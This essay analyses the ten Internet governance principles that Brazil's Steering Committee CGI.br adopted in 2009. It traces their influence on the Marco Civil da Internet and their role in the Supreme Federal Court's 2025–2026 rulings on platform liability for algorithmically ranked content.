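# CGI.br's Ten Principles for Internet Governance and Their Use in Brazil's AI Debate

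## The committee and its ten principles

The Principles for the Governance and Use of the Internet in Brazil are ten short statements that the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br) adopted in 2009. Brazilians often call them the Decalogue. CGI.br is unusual in having members from government, companies, civil-society groups and academia. It oversees the country's .br domain and advises on Internet policy. The Decalogue later became a main source for the Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's 2014 law on Internet rights, and people still cite the principles in disputes over social media platforms and artificial intelligence. How far the principles can settle those disputes depends on the committee's standing and on their exact wording, which is less precise in places than their reputation suggests.

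### What CGI.br is and what it can do

The Ministry of Communications and the Ministry of Science and Technology created the committee in May 1995, and ministers at first appointed its members. In 2003 Casa Civil, the president's executive office, issued *Portaria 739*, which kept that arrangement but required the committee to propose a new governance model by 25 May. In September, the Presidência da República's *Decreto nº 4.829, de 3 de setembro de 2003* (2003) established the new model, and it still defines CGI.br's tasks.

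The committee has 21 seats. According to CGI.br, nine go to government: six ministries or equivalent offices, the telecoms regulator Anatel, the national research council and the council of state science secretaries. Business has four seats, one each for access and content providers, telecoms infrastructure companies, the hardware and software industry, and firms that use the Internet. Non-profit organisations have four, the scientific community has three, and an Internet expert has one. The Ministry of Science and Technology names the expert under the decree, which Abba and Lazzaroni (2013) translated into Italian in *Il Comitato di gestione per l'Internet istituito dal Governo del Brasile*. The 11 business, non-profit and scientific members are elected, and they hold a majority of one.

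The voters are organisations, not individual Internet users. Each must have existed legally for at least two years and votes openly in the electoral college for its sector. Members serve three years without pay. The sectors have voted since 2004. *Como participar das eleições para o CGI.br* (2026), by Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of 43 civil-society and academic organisations, explains how groups can register and vote in this year's election.

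The decree lets a non-profit body run the .br domain, and in 2005 CGI.br created one, NIC.br, which works under the committee's direction. According to Glaser (2009), then the committee's chief executive, one NIC.br unit registered domain names (more than 1.6 million by March 2009), another handled security incidents, and others worked on network engineering and produced statistics on Internet use.

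The committee has real control over the .br domain because it writes the registration rules. Its other powers under the decree are much weaker, mostly to "establish guidelines", "propose", "promote" and "recommend". One clause lets CGI.br decide questions about Internet services that others bring to it, but none of the decree's thirteen articles lets it fine or punish anyone. Binding law on Internet use has to come from Congress, or from a regulator acting under a statute.

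A campaign against spam shows the difference in practice. In April 2009 CGI.br (2009) unanimously recommended that Internet companies block outgoing traffic on port 25, which infected home computers were using to send junk mail. Companies did not have to comply. By June the members were planning to write to Anatel for help. A CGI.br cooperation agreement eventually followed, which Anatel endorsed and companies and associations could choose to join.

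In August 2008, CGI.br's own members were unsure whether it was an organ of government. The question came up during a discussion of telecoms policy, and they put it off to another day, according to the minutes of the meeting, *Ata da Reunião de 08 de Agosto de 2008* (2008).

### How the 2009 resolution came about

In the preamble, CGI.br (2009) explains that the committee needed principles on which to base its own actions and decisions. Jaime Wagner, who held the seat for access and content providers and presented the drafts, likewise observes in CGI.br's *Ata da Reunião de 12 de Setembro de 2008* (2008) that once the decalogue passed, the committee would have to respect it before making decisions and put it into effect in its political work.

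What prompted the drafting is less clear. It may have been a strategic plan, presented by a consultant a month earlier, that had a part on "principles and guidelines" for the committee's work. Senator Eduardo Azeredo's cybercrime bill may also have prompted it. The bill was the next item on the September agenda, and Marcelo Bechara, of the Ministry of Communications, complained that it left unclear who counted as "responsible for providing access". The minutes record no connection between the bill and the principles, though the seventh principle could be read as a reply to it. *Carta dei diritti della Rete* (Cortiana, 2010) places the Brazilian text alongside a campaign for a charter of Internet rights that had begun in Rome, but one Italian observer's view is weak evidence of the committee's motives.

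The drafting took about nine months. By September 2008 there were three versions, with contributions from the foreign ministry's José Vitor Hansem, the academic member Nelson Simões and the committee's coordinator, Augusto Gadelha of the Ministry of Science and Technology. In October the list had thirteen items, according to CGI.br's *Ata da Reunião de 17 de Outubro de 2008* (2008).

By March 2009 Gadelha was complaining about the pace. CGI.br's *Ata da Reuniões dos dias 12 e 13 de Março de 2009* (2009) records that he argued that the list did not need ten principles, that it should mention human rights, and that it should give some guidance on legislation and regulation. Alexandre Annenberg, who represented the telecoms infrastructure companies, wanted something on domain names and intellectual property. Gadelha objected that the text dealt only with national matters and that these concepts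 were complex, and neither subject appears in the final version. The meeting approved eight principles and asked Henrique Faulhaber, from the hardware and software industry, to draft another on legislation and regulation.

The Portuguese version of the resolution places the approval at the committee's fourth ordinary meeting of 2009, but the English version places it at the third. CGI.br's *Ata da Reunião de 24 de Abril de 2009* (2009) records that Gadelha announced the approval of the ten principles at the third meeting, with the reservation that members should bring suggestions to the next meeting on possibly including the regulatory framework. CGI.br's *Ata da Reunião de 05 de Junho de 2009* (2009) records that at the fourth meeting he declared the text approved "after the last adjustments", and the members decided to print it as a leaflet in Portuguese, English and Spanish. The committee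 therefore gave its final approval on 5 June 2009, and the English version probably refers to the provisional approval in April.

Years later, CGI.br's *Nota pública reconhecendo a importância do disposto no art. 19*, a statement about a pending court case on the Marco Civil, described the 2009 decision as multisectoral and unanimous. It is easy to confirm that the decision was multisectoral from the fourteen members who attended in June: five from government, four from business, two from the third sector, two academics and the Internet expert.

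It is less certain that the committee adopted the principles unanimously. The June minutes contain no vote on them, and the resolution lacks the words "por unanimidade" ("unanimously"), which appear in the two resolutions before it that year. But the June minutes also mention no opposition, and the committee's minutes from this period do record some split votes. In August 2008 one member voted against a telecoms paper and two abstained, and in September a seminar grant passed by seven votes to three, with two abstentions. "Consensus", the word CGI.br used in a brochure a few years later, fits the evidence better than a unanimous vote.

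### What the ten principles ask

Three of the principles concern what Internet users are owed, three concern how people should govern the Internet, and four concern the network itself. The resolution rarely specifies who must act, so the third column below is an inference from the wording.

| Principle | What it asks | Who would have to act | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Freedom, privacy and human rights | Use the Internet in ways that respect free expression, privacy and human rights | Everyone, including states and companies | Rights of users |
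| 2. Democratic and collaborative governance | Decide openly and democratically, with all sectors taking part | Whoever governs the Internet, CGI.br included | Ways of deciding |
| 3. Universality | Give everyone access, for the sake of social and human development | Governments and access companies | Rights of users |
| 4. Diversity | Respect and encourage cultural diversity, and impose no beliefs or customs | Governments and anyone else able to impose them | Rights of users |
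| 5. Innovation | Help new technologies and new kinds of use to develop and spread | Whoever governs the Internet | Ways of deciding |
| 6. Network neutrality | Filter or favour traffic only on technical and ethical grounds | Companies that carry traffic | The network |
| 7. Non-liability of the network | Pursue those responsible for unlawful acts, not the means of access and transport | Legislators, courts and police | The network |
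| 8. Functionality, security and stability | Keep the network working through sound technical measures and good practice | Network operators and engineers | The network |
| 9. Standardisation and interoperability | Build on open standards, so that systems work together and anyone can contribute | Standards bodies, manufacturers and developers | The network |
| 10. Legal and regulatory environment | Keep the Internet a space for collaboration | Legislators and regulators | Ways of deciding |

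The second principle describes CGI.br itself. It uses the word "multilateral", which usually refers to dealings between states, but it also calls for the participation of the various sectors of society. This is now usually called multistakeholder governance, in which government, business, civil society and technical or academic experts share the decisions.

Network neutrality is the most concrete of the ten principles. In the brochure's example, a telecoms company may sell faster and slower connections, but it may not slow down or block a particular site or application within the speed a customer has paid for. The principle allows filtering for technical or ethical reasons. The port 25 measure, which CGI.br recommended at the same meeting where it provisionally approved the Decalogue, was a filter, and it fits the technical exception fairly well. The resolution does not define what counts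 as an "ethical" reason.

The tenth principle is surprisingly thin, given that its subject delayed the final text. Under it, the law should preserve the Internet's dynamics as a space for collaboration, but it gives no direct guidance on whether there should be more regulation or less. People can cite it whether they think new rules would stifle collaboration or think a few dominant companies are already stifling it.

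The Decalogue does not mention artificial intelligence or algorithms. The closest reference is the fifth principle's general mention of "new technologies", which in context means technologies for using and reaching the Internet. The Decalogue was meant to guide the committee's own decisions, so applying it to an AI system extends it both to people outside the committee and to a subject its drafters did not write about.

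### The seventh principle, in two languages

The seventh principle has caused the most argument, starting with its Portuguese heading, *inimputabilidade da rede*. According to CGI.br's brochure, the term comes from criminal law, where it describes a person who cannot answer for an offence and so bears no guilt. Applied to a network it is a metaphor, and translators have struggled with it. An English version from June 2009, forwarded to a mailing list by Senges in *Brazilian Internet Principles* (2010), translates it as "Network unaccountability". CGI.br's *Principles for the governance and use of the Internet* uses "Non-liability of network intermediaries", while another of CGI.br's English pages uses "Non-liability of the network".

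The heading varies across the three English versions, but the sentence beneath it is the same in all of them and follows the Portuguese closely. It requires action against unlawful conduct to target those responsible and not "os meios de acesso e transporte", the means of access and transport. Read literally, that phrase covers companies that carry everyone's traffic without publishing any of it, both the one that connects a household to the Internet and those whose cables and routers take the data onward.

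"Intermediaries" is a much broader category. It normally covers any company between the person who posts something and the person who sees it, which adds web hosts, search engines, video sites and social networks.

Suppose a user uploads a defamatory video. On the narrow reading, the victim should take action against the uploader, not the broadband company. The principle doesn't cover the video site, because storing and displaying a video is not a means of access or transport. A legislature could make the site liable if it ignored a complaint, or only if it disobeyed a court order, and both rules would be compatible with the Decalogue. On the wide reading, the site has the same protection as the broadband company, and a law that made it liable for the user's video would conflict with the principle.

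CGI.br itself read the seventh principle broadly while the Marco Civil was still a bill. The brochure argues that those who offer services for hosting or publishing messages should not be civilly liable for what third parties post, and presents this as a guarantee of the principle. It supports this reading with a paraphrase that shifts the protection from the means of access and transport to those who operate "os meios utilizados para uso da Internet" (the means used to use the Internet), which could include almost any online service.

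The narrow reading fits the principle's wording better, since the drafters wrote "access and transport" when hosting services were already familiar and could have added hosting. But the committee is entitled to interpret its own resolution, and there is a decent argument for the wide reading. If hosts are liable for what users post, they will tend to delete lawful material to be safe, which is hard to reconcile with the principle's closing requirement that any action preserve freedom, privacy and human rights.

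Even on the wide reading, a company that wrote the defamatory caption itself would be answerable for it, whatever protection it had as an intermediary. The Portuguese text directs action at the *responsáveis finais*, those ultimately responsible, and does not limit them to users.

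## What the Marco Civil took from the principles

The Marco Civil da Internet repeats some of the Decalogue's phrases almost word for word and, unlike the Decalogue, could bind people outside CGI.br. But Brazil would probably have had a law of this kind without the Decalogue, because the campaign for one began as opposition to a criminal-law bill.

### From a cybercrime bill to a civil law

The criminal bill was the one on CGI.br's agenda in September 2008. Deputy Luiz Piauhylino had introduced it in 1999, and it became known as the Azeredo bill after Senator Azeredo amended it. People could have gone to prison for up to four years for unlocking a phone or copying songs from a CD to another device, according to *Notes on the creation and impacts of Brazil's Internet Bill of Rights* (Souza, Steibel and Lemos, 2017). Opponents gathered 150,000 signatures against the bill and nicknamed it "Digital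 AI-5", after a decree the military dictatorship had used to restrict basic rights.

In May 2007 Ronaldo Lemos proposed in the newspaper *Folha de São Paulo* that Brazil adopt a civil framework for the Internet, or *marco civil*, instead of a criminal one. The government took up the idea in 2009, after President Lula told a free-software conference that Brazil did not need a criminal law for the Internet. The Ministry of Justice then worked with the Rio de Janeiro law school of the Fundação Getulio Vargas (FGV), a private university, to organise an online consultation.

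The consultation opened in October 2009. For about 50 days the organisers took comments on users' rights, companies' responsibilities and guidelines for government, and received some 800 contributions. In April and May 2010 they put a draft text online, which drew more than 1,100 comments and over 20 submissions from institutions, as Araujo Monteiro Neto (2018) recounts in *The Operation of Multistakeholderism in Brazilian Internet Governance*. The organisers chose to leave out the management of domain names, the one area where CGI.br has real control.

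The government sent the bill to Congress in August 2011, where it stalled. The rapporteur in the Chamber of Deputies, Alessandro Molon, held dozens of hearings, but within two years the bill came up for a vote eight times without being voted on. Edward Snowden revived it in 2013 when he disclosed that the US National Security Agency had spied on Brazilian companies and officials and monitored President Dilma Rousseff's mobile phone.

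In a speech at the United Nations on 24 September 2013, Rousseff called for an international framework for the Internet and listed five principles for it. These closely follow the first, second, third, fourth and sixth principles of the Decalogue, although the passage does not name CGI.br. She left out the other five, including the non-liability principle. On 8 October CGI.br (2013) passed a resolution backing the speech, and especially what it called her "explicit reference" to the 2009 principles.

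Rousseff also declared the bill urgent, which gave each house 45 days to vote before the delay began to block other bills. The Senate passed it on 22 April 2014. Rousseff signed it the next day at the opening of NETmundial, an international meeting on Internet governance that Brazil was hosting.

### How much came from the Decalogue

In 2012, when CGI.br urged Congress to pass the Marco Civil bill, it called its principles "uma das bases conceituais" (one of the conceptual bases) of the bill. It made a stronger claim in its 2013 booklet on the bill, where it called the resolution that set out the principles the "principal elemento de inspiração" (main source of inspiration).

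The more modest version is easier to defend. For a master's dissertation at the University of São Paulo, *Direito, democracia e cultura digital*, Brito Cruz (2015) interviewed the people who ran the consultation. The evidence suggested that it served as an alternative to a debate in Congress that criminal-law bills had blocked. Souza and colleagues also present the law as a reaction to the Azeredo bill. They are not neutral, since some of them helped design the consultation and Lemos coined the law's name, but Brito Cruz independently reached much the same conclusion.

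The Decalogue and the Marco Civil may both have been responses to the cybercrime bill. Araujo Monteiro Neto describes the Decalogue that way, and dates CGI.br's decision to write it to 4 May 2007, less than three weeks before Lemos's article.

CGI.br has a much stronger case on the wording. The fifth principle calls for the "ampla difusão de novas tecnologias e modelos de uso e acesso" (wide spread of new technologies and models of use and access), and the same eleven words appear in Article 4. The eighth principle became an item of Article 3 with only small grammatical changes. Both passages were already in the bill that reached Congress in 2011, according to *Tabela comparativa da redação das versões do Substitutivo do Dep. Alessandro Molon* (Pimenta, Wagner and Canabarro, 2014), which compares six versions. The bill's drafters almost certainly worked from the resolution.

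The table matches each principle with its nearest counterpart in the official text, the Câmara dos Deputados' *Lei nº 12.965, de 23 de abril de 2014* (2014).

| Principle | Nearest provisions | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Freedom, privacy and human rights | Arts. 2, 3 (I–III), 7 and 8 | Kept and expanded, with personal data added |
| 2. Democratic and collaborative governance | Art. 24 (I) | Narrowed to a guideline for public authorities |
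| 3. Universality | Arts. 4 (I) and 7 | Kept, as a right of access that the law aims to promote |
| 4. Diversity | Art. 2 (III) | Narrowed: no bar on imposing beliefs or customs |
| 5. Innovation | Art. 4 (III) | Almost unchanged |
| 6. Network neutrality | Arts. 3 (IV) and 9 | Kept and turned into a detailed duty, without the "ethical" exception |
| 7. Non-liability of the network | Arts. 3 (VI), 18 and 19 | Reworded, and extended to application providers |
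| 8. Functionality, security and stability | Art. 3 (V) | Almost unchanged |
| 9. Standardisation and interoperability | Arts. 4 (IV) and 24 (IV–V) | Mostly kept, without the call for everyone to take part in development |
| 10. Legal and regulatory environment | None clear | Echoes in Arts. 2 (IV), 3 (VII) and 6 |

Araujo Monteiro Neto goes further and finds that all the values in the principles entered the law. That is roughly right for nine of the ten principles, on a loose reading of "values". The tenth was hard to enact because it is an instruction to legislators on how to legislate. The closest provision is probably Article 6, which requires anyone interpreting the law to consider the nature of the Internet and its customs.

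The law also contains much that the Decalogue lacks, such as free enterprise, competition and consumer protection. Its record-keeping rules, also absent from the Decalogue, fit poorly with the first principle's commitment to privacy. Connection companies must keep records for a year of when users go online, and commercial application providers must keep records of access to their services for six months. When CGI.br praised the bill in its booklet, the bill still let application providers choose whether to keep such records.

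Other additions strengthened privacy. Article 11 requires anyone who collects personal data in Brazil to respect Brazilian privacy law. In the comparison by Pimenta and colleagues, that article first appears in the version of 5 November 2013, six weeks after Rousseff's speech, so the Snowden disclosures probably affected the bill's content as well as its timing.

### Network neutrality becomes Article 9

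The sixth principle is a single sentence that doesn't specify who must follow it. Article 9 of the Marco Civil puts the duty on whoever transmits, switches or routes data. They must treat all packets equally, whatever their content, origin, destination, service, device or application. Subject to the rest of the article, they also may not block, monitor, filter or analyse the packets' contents.

A company may discriminate between kinds of traffic only when this is technically indispensable to providing services properly or when it gives priority to emergency services. Even then, it must act proportionately, tell its users in advance and avoid anti-competitive conduct. For instance, it could hold back junk traffic that threatened its network, but it could not slow a rival's video service to help its own. The Marco Civil omits the Decalogue's "ethical" grounds, so a measure like CGI.br's block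 on port 25 would now need a technical justification.

Telecoms companies lobbied hard for amendments to this article that would have let them sell segmented packages of data and connection. Their association, Sinditelebrasil, argued that Anatel already regulated the sector. Molon replied that neutrality was "non-negotiable".

Icict/Fiocruz, the communication institute of a public health foundation, blames the exceptions in the final law on the telecoms lobby. The drafts only partly support this. The 2011 bill already allowed discrimination for "necessary" technical reasons, and in July 2012 Molon changed the word to the stricter "indispensable" while adding the exception for emergency services. CGI.br endorsed his report that same month. Lobbying more likely explains a clause in Article 3 that protects the freedom of business models, which Molon added in December 2013 after negotiating with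 a wide group of deputies. But even that clause only protects business models that don't conflict with the law's other principles. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *World Politics of Security* says the draft's core principles came through Congress intact, which is closer to the truth, at least on neutrality.

The second fight was over who would write the detailed rules. Molon's 2012 text left them to a presidential decree, to be issued after hearing CGI.br's recommendations. Anatel objected. At a hearing in August 2013, one of its directors, Jarbas Valente, argued that existing telecoms law already made neutrality Anatel's responsibility, and criticised the bill for moving that power to CGI.br. Marcelo Bechara, another Anatel director, later described the whole process as "a dispute over who would regulate the Internet".

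CGI.br was nearly left out of Article 9, which covers net neutrality. The December 2013 and February 2014 versions of the bill do not mention it there. The final law restored the committee's role alongside Anatel, the telecommunications regulator. The president must consult both before regulating exceptions to net neutrality, but the article does not require the president to follow their advice. Decree 8.771 of 2016 divided the work between them. According to Araujo Monteiro Neto, CGI.br sets policy guidelines and Anatel oversees how companies apply them.

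### Liability and the court order

The drafters changed the basic idea of the seventh principle as well as its details. The Decalogue protects the means of access and transport, while the corresponding item in Article 3 calls for holding agents responsible "de acordo com suas atividades" (according to their activities). That wording can justify light treatment for a company that only carries data and heavier duties for one that does more with a user's post.

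Article 18 is the closest match to the Decalogue. A connection provider, such as a household's broadband company, is not civilly liable for harm caused by other people's content, and there is no court-order exception. This article alone would have protected the "means of access" in the literal sense, but Congress went further.

Article 19 reaches much further, because it covers application providers. The law defines Internet applications as functions that people can use through a connected device, including social networks, search engines and video sites. As Congress passed it, the article made these companies civilly liable for users' content only if they disobeyed a specific court order to remove it. Its stated purpose, given in its opening words, was to secure freedom of expression and prevent censorship. The Supreme Federal Court (STF) narrowed the article in 2025.

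If the victim of the defamatory video complained directly to the video site, the site could leave the video up without becoming liable for the harm. The victim would have to go to court, possibly a small-claims court, where a judge could order removal before the final judgment if the evidence was strong enough. The order was void unless it identified the video precisely. The victim could claim damages from the site only if it then failed to act by the deadline, within the technical limits of its service. The uploader had no such protection. The site could also delete the video under its own rules, since Article 19 dealt with liability for content and did not forbid voluntary removal.

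This system is attractive because a judge decides what is unlawful, rather than a company worried about liability. In its booklet, CGI.br warned that a lack of clear rules would lead to removals without a proper trial and to private deals based on arbitrary criteria. The drawback is that victims have to sue, and the harm can continue while they do.

The booklet's main example is strange, though. Police arrested the head of Google in Brazil after the company failed to obey an electoral court's order to remove YouTube videos criticising a candidate for mayor. Article 19 would not have protected Google from civil liability, because disobeying a court order triggers that liability. The article also does not deal with arrest or criminal liability.

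On the narrow reading, the Decalogue left room for either a complaint or a court order as the trigger, and the Marco Civil uses both. Under Article 21, a notice from a person shown in private sexual images published without consent is enough, and a site that fails to remove the images diligently can be liable. Congress also treated copyright separately, leaving it to existing copyright law until it passed a specific rule.

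### CGI.br's place in the law

CGI.br still cites Article 24 as a basis for its role. The article sets guidelines for how federal, state and municipal authorities should develop the Internet in Brazil. The first is to establish governance that is "multiparticipativa" (open to many participants), transparent, collaborative and democratic, with government, business, civil society and academia taking part. This improves on the second principle of the Decalogue by naming the sectors and dropping the confusing word "multilateral". The second guideline is to promote the rational management, expansion and use of the Internet "com participação do Comitê Gestor" (with the Steering Committee's participation).

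Being named in the Marco Civil gave CGI.br legal protection it had lacked. Its structure and tasks rested on the 2003 decree, which a president could replace without Congress's approval, whereas only Congress can remove the committee's name from a statute. But the protection is fairly weak. Article 24 does not fix the committee's membership, guarantee its elections or let it issue binding rules. It also does not define "participation", so a government that merely consulted CGI.br could plausibly say it had complied.

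## The dispute over liability when platforms rank content

As Congress wrote it, Article 19 of the Marco Civil gave a small web host and a global social network the same protection. Neither owed damages for a user's post unless it had disobeyed a court order to remove the post. Two cases challenging that protection reached the Supreme Federal Court (STF) in 2017, according to ARTIGO 19, a free-expression group named after Article 19 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

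The STF's *Responsabilidade de plataformas digitais por conteúdo de terceiros* summarises the facts of two cases. In one, someone used a fake Facebook profile in another person's name to insult people, and Facebook left it up after a complaint. In the other, users of the social network Orkut set up a community to mock a teacher, and Orkut refused to delete it because it saw no breach of the law or its own rules. Both companies removed the material when a court ordered them to, and argued that they therefore owed the victims nothing.

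### Three views of Article 19

CGI.br at first wanted to keep Article 19 unchanged. In its public note on the Facebook case, it quoted the seventh principle and concluded that the article was "coerente e em harmonia" (consistent and in harmony) with the Decalogue.

The best argument for this view is that a company will delete posts when in doubt if it may have to pay for those it keeps but pays nothing for those it wrongly deletes. Lawful criticism of a politician or an employer could then disappear without a judge seeing it. Justice André Mendonça voted along these lines. Itabira Online reports his view that platforms are not responsible for how their users exercise free speech.

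The appeal to the Decalogue is weaker because it holds only if the principle is read broadly. CGI.br applied the phrase "means of access and transport" to application providers without explaining why a social network would count as such a means.

By 2024, CGI.br was arguing in its *Nota Pública sobre a constitucionalidade do Artigo 19 do Marco Civil* that social networks and search engines were no longer neutral intermediaries, because they direct content through recommendation algorithms, ranking and paid promotion. The committee still held that Article 19 was constitutional and worked for application providers in general, but it wanted the law to define liability separately for such services when they are not neutral, and to increase it for distributing harmful content.

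This position would protect the thousands of other companies and organisations on the Internet. A court that struck down Article 19 because of a few very large platforms would expose all of them to greater liability. But Article 19 doesn't distinguish between neutral and non-neutral application providers, so a court would have to add the distinction. CGI.br based it on Article 3 of the Marco Civil, which holds agents responsible according to their activities, and did not cite the Decalogue. The phrase *inimputabilidade da rede* appears in the note only in a quotation from a submission that CGI.br and NIC.br had made to the court.

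Critics of Article 19 thought it protected victims too little. Cortez and Pilati, in *O entendimento do STF sobre os Temas 533 e 987*, argue that the rule depends on a court acting in time, but a viral post may do its damage before a judge reads the complaint. Victims also have to find the material, gather evidence and pay for a lawsuit, which is hardest for people who are already vulnerable. And because liability depends only on whether a company obeyed a court order, what the company did earlier to spread the post doesn't count.

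According to Correio Braziliense (2025), STF justice Dias Toffoli found Article 19 unconstitutional because it could not protect fundamental rights online, and his colleague Alexandre de Moraes argued that positioning, promoting and monetising content should make platforms liable. Moraes also argued that platforms police copyright only because failing to do so costs them money. The copyright example suggests that companies respond to the threat of liability, but that is also why defenders of Article 19 expect them to delete too much.

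Cortez and Pilati accept that risk and would keep the court-order rule, but add duties of care that depend on the type of content and the platform's role in amplifying it. Their proposal is fairly close to CGI.br's 2024 position, except that the committee thought the existing article could be constitutional without being partly struck down.

### Is a ranking service still a "means"?

The dispute is over whether a service that selects content by algorithm is still a "means" under the seventh principle. If ranking only delivers other people's speech, whoever wrote an unlawful post is solely responsible for it. If ranking is the company's own act, the company shares responsibility for who saw the post, because even the wide reading of the principle does not protect a company from liability for its own acts.

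Ranking alone seems too weak a basis for liability. Any service with more posts than a user can read has to put them in some order, and a search engine that did not rank would be useless. An algorithm can recommend a post that nobody at the company has seen. But a company that tunes its ranking to hold people's attention is making a commercial choice that a cable operator does not make. It is reasonable to hold the company liable for that choice without treating it as the author of everything it recommends. It could be liable, for example, if it keeps recommending a post after a credible warning.

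Suppose a user makes a video promoting a fraudulent investment scheme and posts it on a personal website and a social network. A hosting company stores the website, the social network recommends the video to people who have watched videos about saving money, and a broadband company carries both copies.

The broadband company is a means of access on any reading of the Decalogue, and Article 18 of the Marco Civil protects it. The hosting company only keeps the file available, while the social network chooses an audience for the video and may have shown it to people who would never have looked for it. Article 19 as enacted did not distinguish between the hosting company and the social network.

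CGI.br built its typology of providers around that difference. In CGI.br's *Tipologia de provedores de aplicação e responsabilidade civil aplicável*, a set of slides prepared for the STF debate, there are three groups:

- Classic intermediaries perform basic functions at the core of the network, such as running backbones, registering domain names and exchanging traffic. They do not interfere with content.
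- Providers with little or no intervention, such as e-mail services, may sometimes affect what users see, but their business does not depend on it.
- Active providers, such as social networks, organise and deliver content by algorithm. They tend to have many users, profit from holding attention and create what CGI.br calls systemic risks.

The hosting company could belong to either of the groups that do not actively distribute content. The slides mention storage as a classic function but do not list web hosting among the examples. CGI.br would keep Article 19 for both groups, so the choice does not affect the result. Only the social network could lose its protection. The slides do not specify whether it should then be liable without fault, because its business creates the risk, or only if it failed to take proper care.

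The published version, CGI.br's *Tipologia de Provedores de Aplicação*, separates the core of the network more sharply. Companies in the core do not need the content of messages to do their work, so CGI.br places them outside the debate about Article 19. This position is close to the literal wording of the seventh principle.

### What the STF decided

On 26 June 2025 the STF ruled by eight votes to three that Article 19 was partially unconstitutional because it gave too little protection to fundamental rights and democracy. Mendonça, Edson Fachin and Nunes Marques dissented. The justices then adopted by consensus rules that apply until Congress passes a new law. They revised these rules in June 2026, after companies and others asked for clarification. The table compares the two versions. The 2026 text comes from Toffoli's *Proposta consolidada*, and its main points match the account of the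 final ruling in WILMap's *Supreme Court themes 533 and 987*, an entry in a Stanford database on intermediary liability.

| Content or service | Rule of June 2025 | Change in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Most crimes and unlawful acts, and fake accounts | Liability if the provider fails to remove the material after a notice | Liability shared with the author, but none if a careful review leaves reasonable doubt about illegality |
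| Attacks on honour, such as defamation | Liability only after disobeying a court order; identical copies of material a court has already condemned must come down on notice | Now covers civil wrongs as well as crimes |
| Paid advertising and promotion, and artificial distribution | Presumption of liability, even without notice, unless the provider acted diligently and in reasonable time | Presumption of fault, which the provider can rebut |
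| A closed list of grave crimes, including terrorism, child sexual abuse and attacks on democracy | Liability for systemic failure to prevent or remove the material, even without notice | Provider or author can ask a judge to block a removal in advance |
| E-mail, closed meetings and private messages | Article 19 still applies | Article 19 also applies to other services that do not interfere in the flow of information |
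| Online marketplaces | Consumer law applies | None |

The court rejected liability without fault for all of these cases, which ruled out one of the options in CGI.br's slides. A single post about a listed grave crime does not prove systemic failure, but the provider can still be liable if it ignores a notice about that post. Providers must also set up complaint systems, let users contest removals, publish annual reports and keep a legal representative in Brazil.

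Under the 2025 rules, a victim of the investment fraud could notify the social network, which would risk liability if it left the video up. If the fraudster had paid to promote the video, no notice would be needed, and the network would have to show that it had acted diligently. Liability for a defamatory video would still require a court order, but if whoever posted it had paid to promote it, that requirement would seem to conflict with the rule on paid promotion.

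Ordinary recommendation does not trigger the presumption. A network that recommends the fraud to a million people for free probably falls under the same notice rule as one that shows it only to the user's followers. The 2025 text covered artificial distribution by "chatbot ou robôs" (chatbots or robots), but this seems to mean networks of automated accounts, not a platform's own recommendation system. The 2026 text refers instead to artificial mechanisms for spreading unlawful content inorganically. The law firm Trench Rossi Watanabe's *Brazilian Supreme Court refines its decision on application providers’ liability* (2026) explains the change as a way to avoid implying that automation is unlawful in itself.

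In 2025, the hosting company was not on the short list of services that kept Article 19's protection, so it apparently faced the same notice rule as the social network. The 2026 exception for services that do not interfere in the flow of information probably restores its protection. The wording closely resembles CGI.br's typology, which also sorts providers by their interference in the flow of information. This resemblance suggests but doesn't prove that the justices took the test from the committee.

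Providers still have an incentive to delete lawful posts, because they owe no compensation if they remove a post as one of the listed grave crimes and a judge later orders its return. The reasonable-doubt exception should reduce this incentive under the notice rule, since a provider can now keep a borderline post if it can show that it examined the complaint properly. Small providers may still find deletion cheaper than documenting a careful review.

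ARTIGO 19's more basic objection is that the STF's rules mainly strengthen moderation, which removes posts after publication. The group thinks the main problem is curation, the commercial selection of what to amplify, and would require platforms to work with competing services and let users choose someone else's curation. Maranhão and Melo (2026) likewise argue in *Qual regulação para as redes digitais?* that court decisions don't address the underlying problem and that Brazil lacks a law requiring platforms to be transparent.

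### The decrees and the final ruling

On 21 May 2026, before the STF had finished, the federal government published Decrees 12.975 and 12.976, which took effect on 20 July. According to the law firm BMA, they replace a mostly reactive system with one based on duties and give the National Data Protection Agency (ANPD) power to regulate and supervise it. TozziniFreire's *Brasil* (2026) explains that the decrees cover application providers that intermediate other people's content, including social networks and video platforms.

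In its *Nota Pública sobre os Decretos nos. 12.975/2026 e 12.976/2026* (2026), CGI.br supported the decrees, welcomed the use of its typology and emphasised the duty of care, especially for protecting women online. It argued that the decrees posed no risk to free expression because they required transparency, clear criteria and a way to contest removals. That conclusion is too confident, because those safeguards help a user whose post has been deleted but do not take away the company's reason to delete it.

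The committee had commented on the proposal beforehand, based only on what the government had shown it, and promised a more detailed opinion later. It also warned that the STF's pending decision might require changes to the decrees. Unlike the 2024 note, its comments cite the Decalogue by name, along with the typology and a newer set of principles for social media.

On 17 June 2026, the STF ruled on the thirteen requests for clarification. Coutinho (2026), in *STF dá 60 dias para plataformas se adequarem às novas regras*, reports that the result was unanimous and immediately final. The justices still disagreed on details; according to Toffoli's text, for instance, Flávio Dino opposed the reasonable-doubt exception. Providers had 60 days from 18 June to implement the duty of care for grave crimes, but the other rules generally apply from 5 August 2025.

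The final text also recognises the executive's power to regulate these duties. Trench Rossi Watanabe reads this as a possible acknowledgement of the May decrees. The text does not set deadlines for answering notices or detailed requirements for a valid notice. Some justices had proposed limiting the duty of care to manifestly unlawful content, but the final text does not include that limit. Judges and the ANPD will have to work out much of this case by case.

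### New principles for social media

While the STF case was under way, CGI.br was writing a second set of ten principles, this time only for social media. It held a public consultation in May and June 2025 and approved the text over two meetings, on 18 July and 4 August, according to the resolution, CGI.br (2025). The minutes of the August meeting, CGI.br (2025), call the draft a "decálogo". The research institute IRIS (2025) credits the consultation with adding a reference to due process in content moderation.

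CGI.br's *Princípios para a Regulação de Plataformas de Redes Sociais* keeps several of the 2009 themes, including human rights, innovation, interoperability and multistakeholder governance. It adds national sovereignty and jurisdiction, which come first on the list, as well as users' control over their data, the integrity of information, transparency about algorithms, and rules that vary with a platform's size and impact. It has no counterpart to network neutrality, which makes sense because social networks do not carry the Internet's traffic.

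The 2025 principles also omit non-liability. The eighth, on prevention and responsibility, requires platforms to reduce systemic risks arising from the design, operation and rules of their services, and to repair any harm those risks cause. In the fraud example, under the 2009 principle, the victim would pursue the person who made the video. Under the 2025 principle, it would also matter whether the network's recommendation system made such frauds easy to spread and whether the company had done enough about it.

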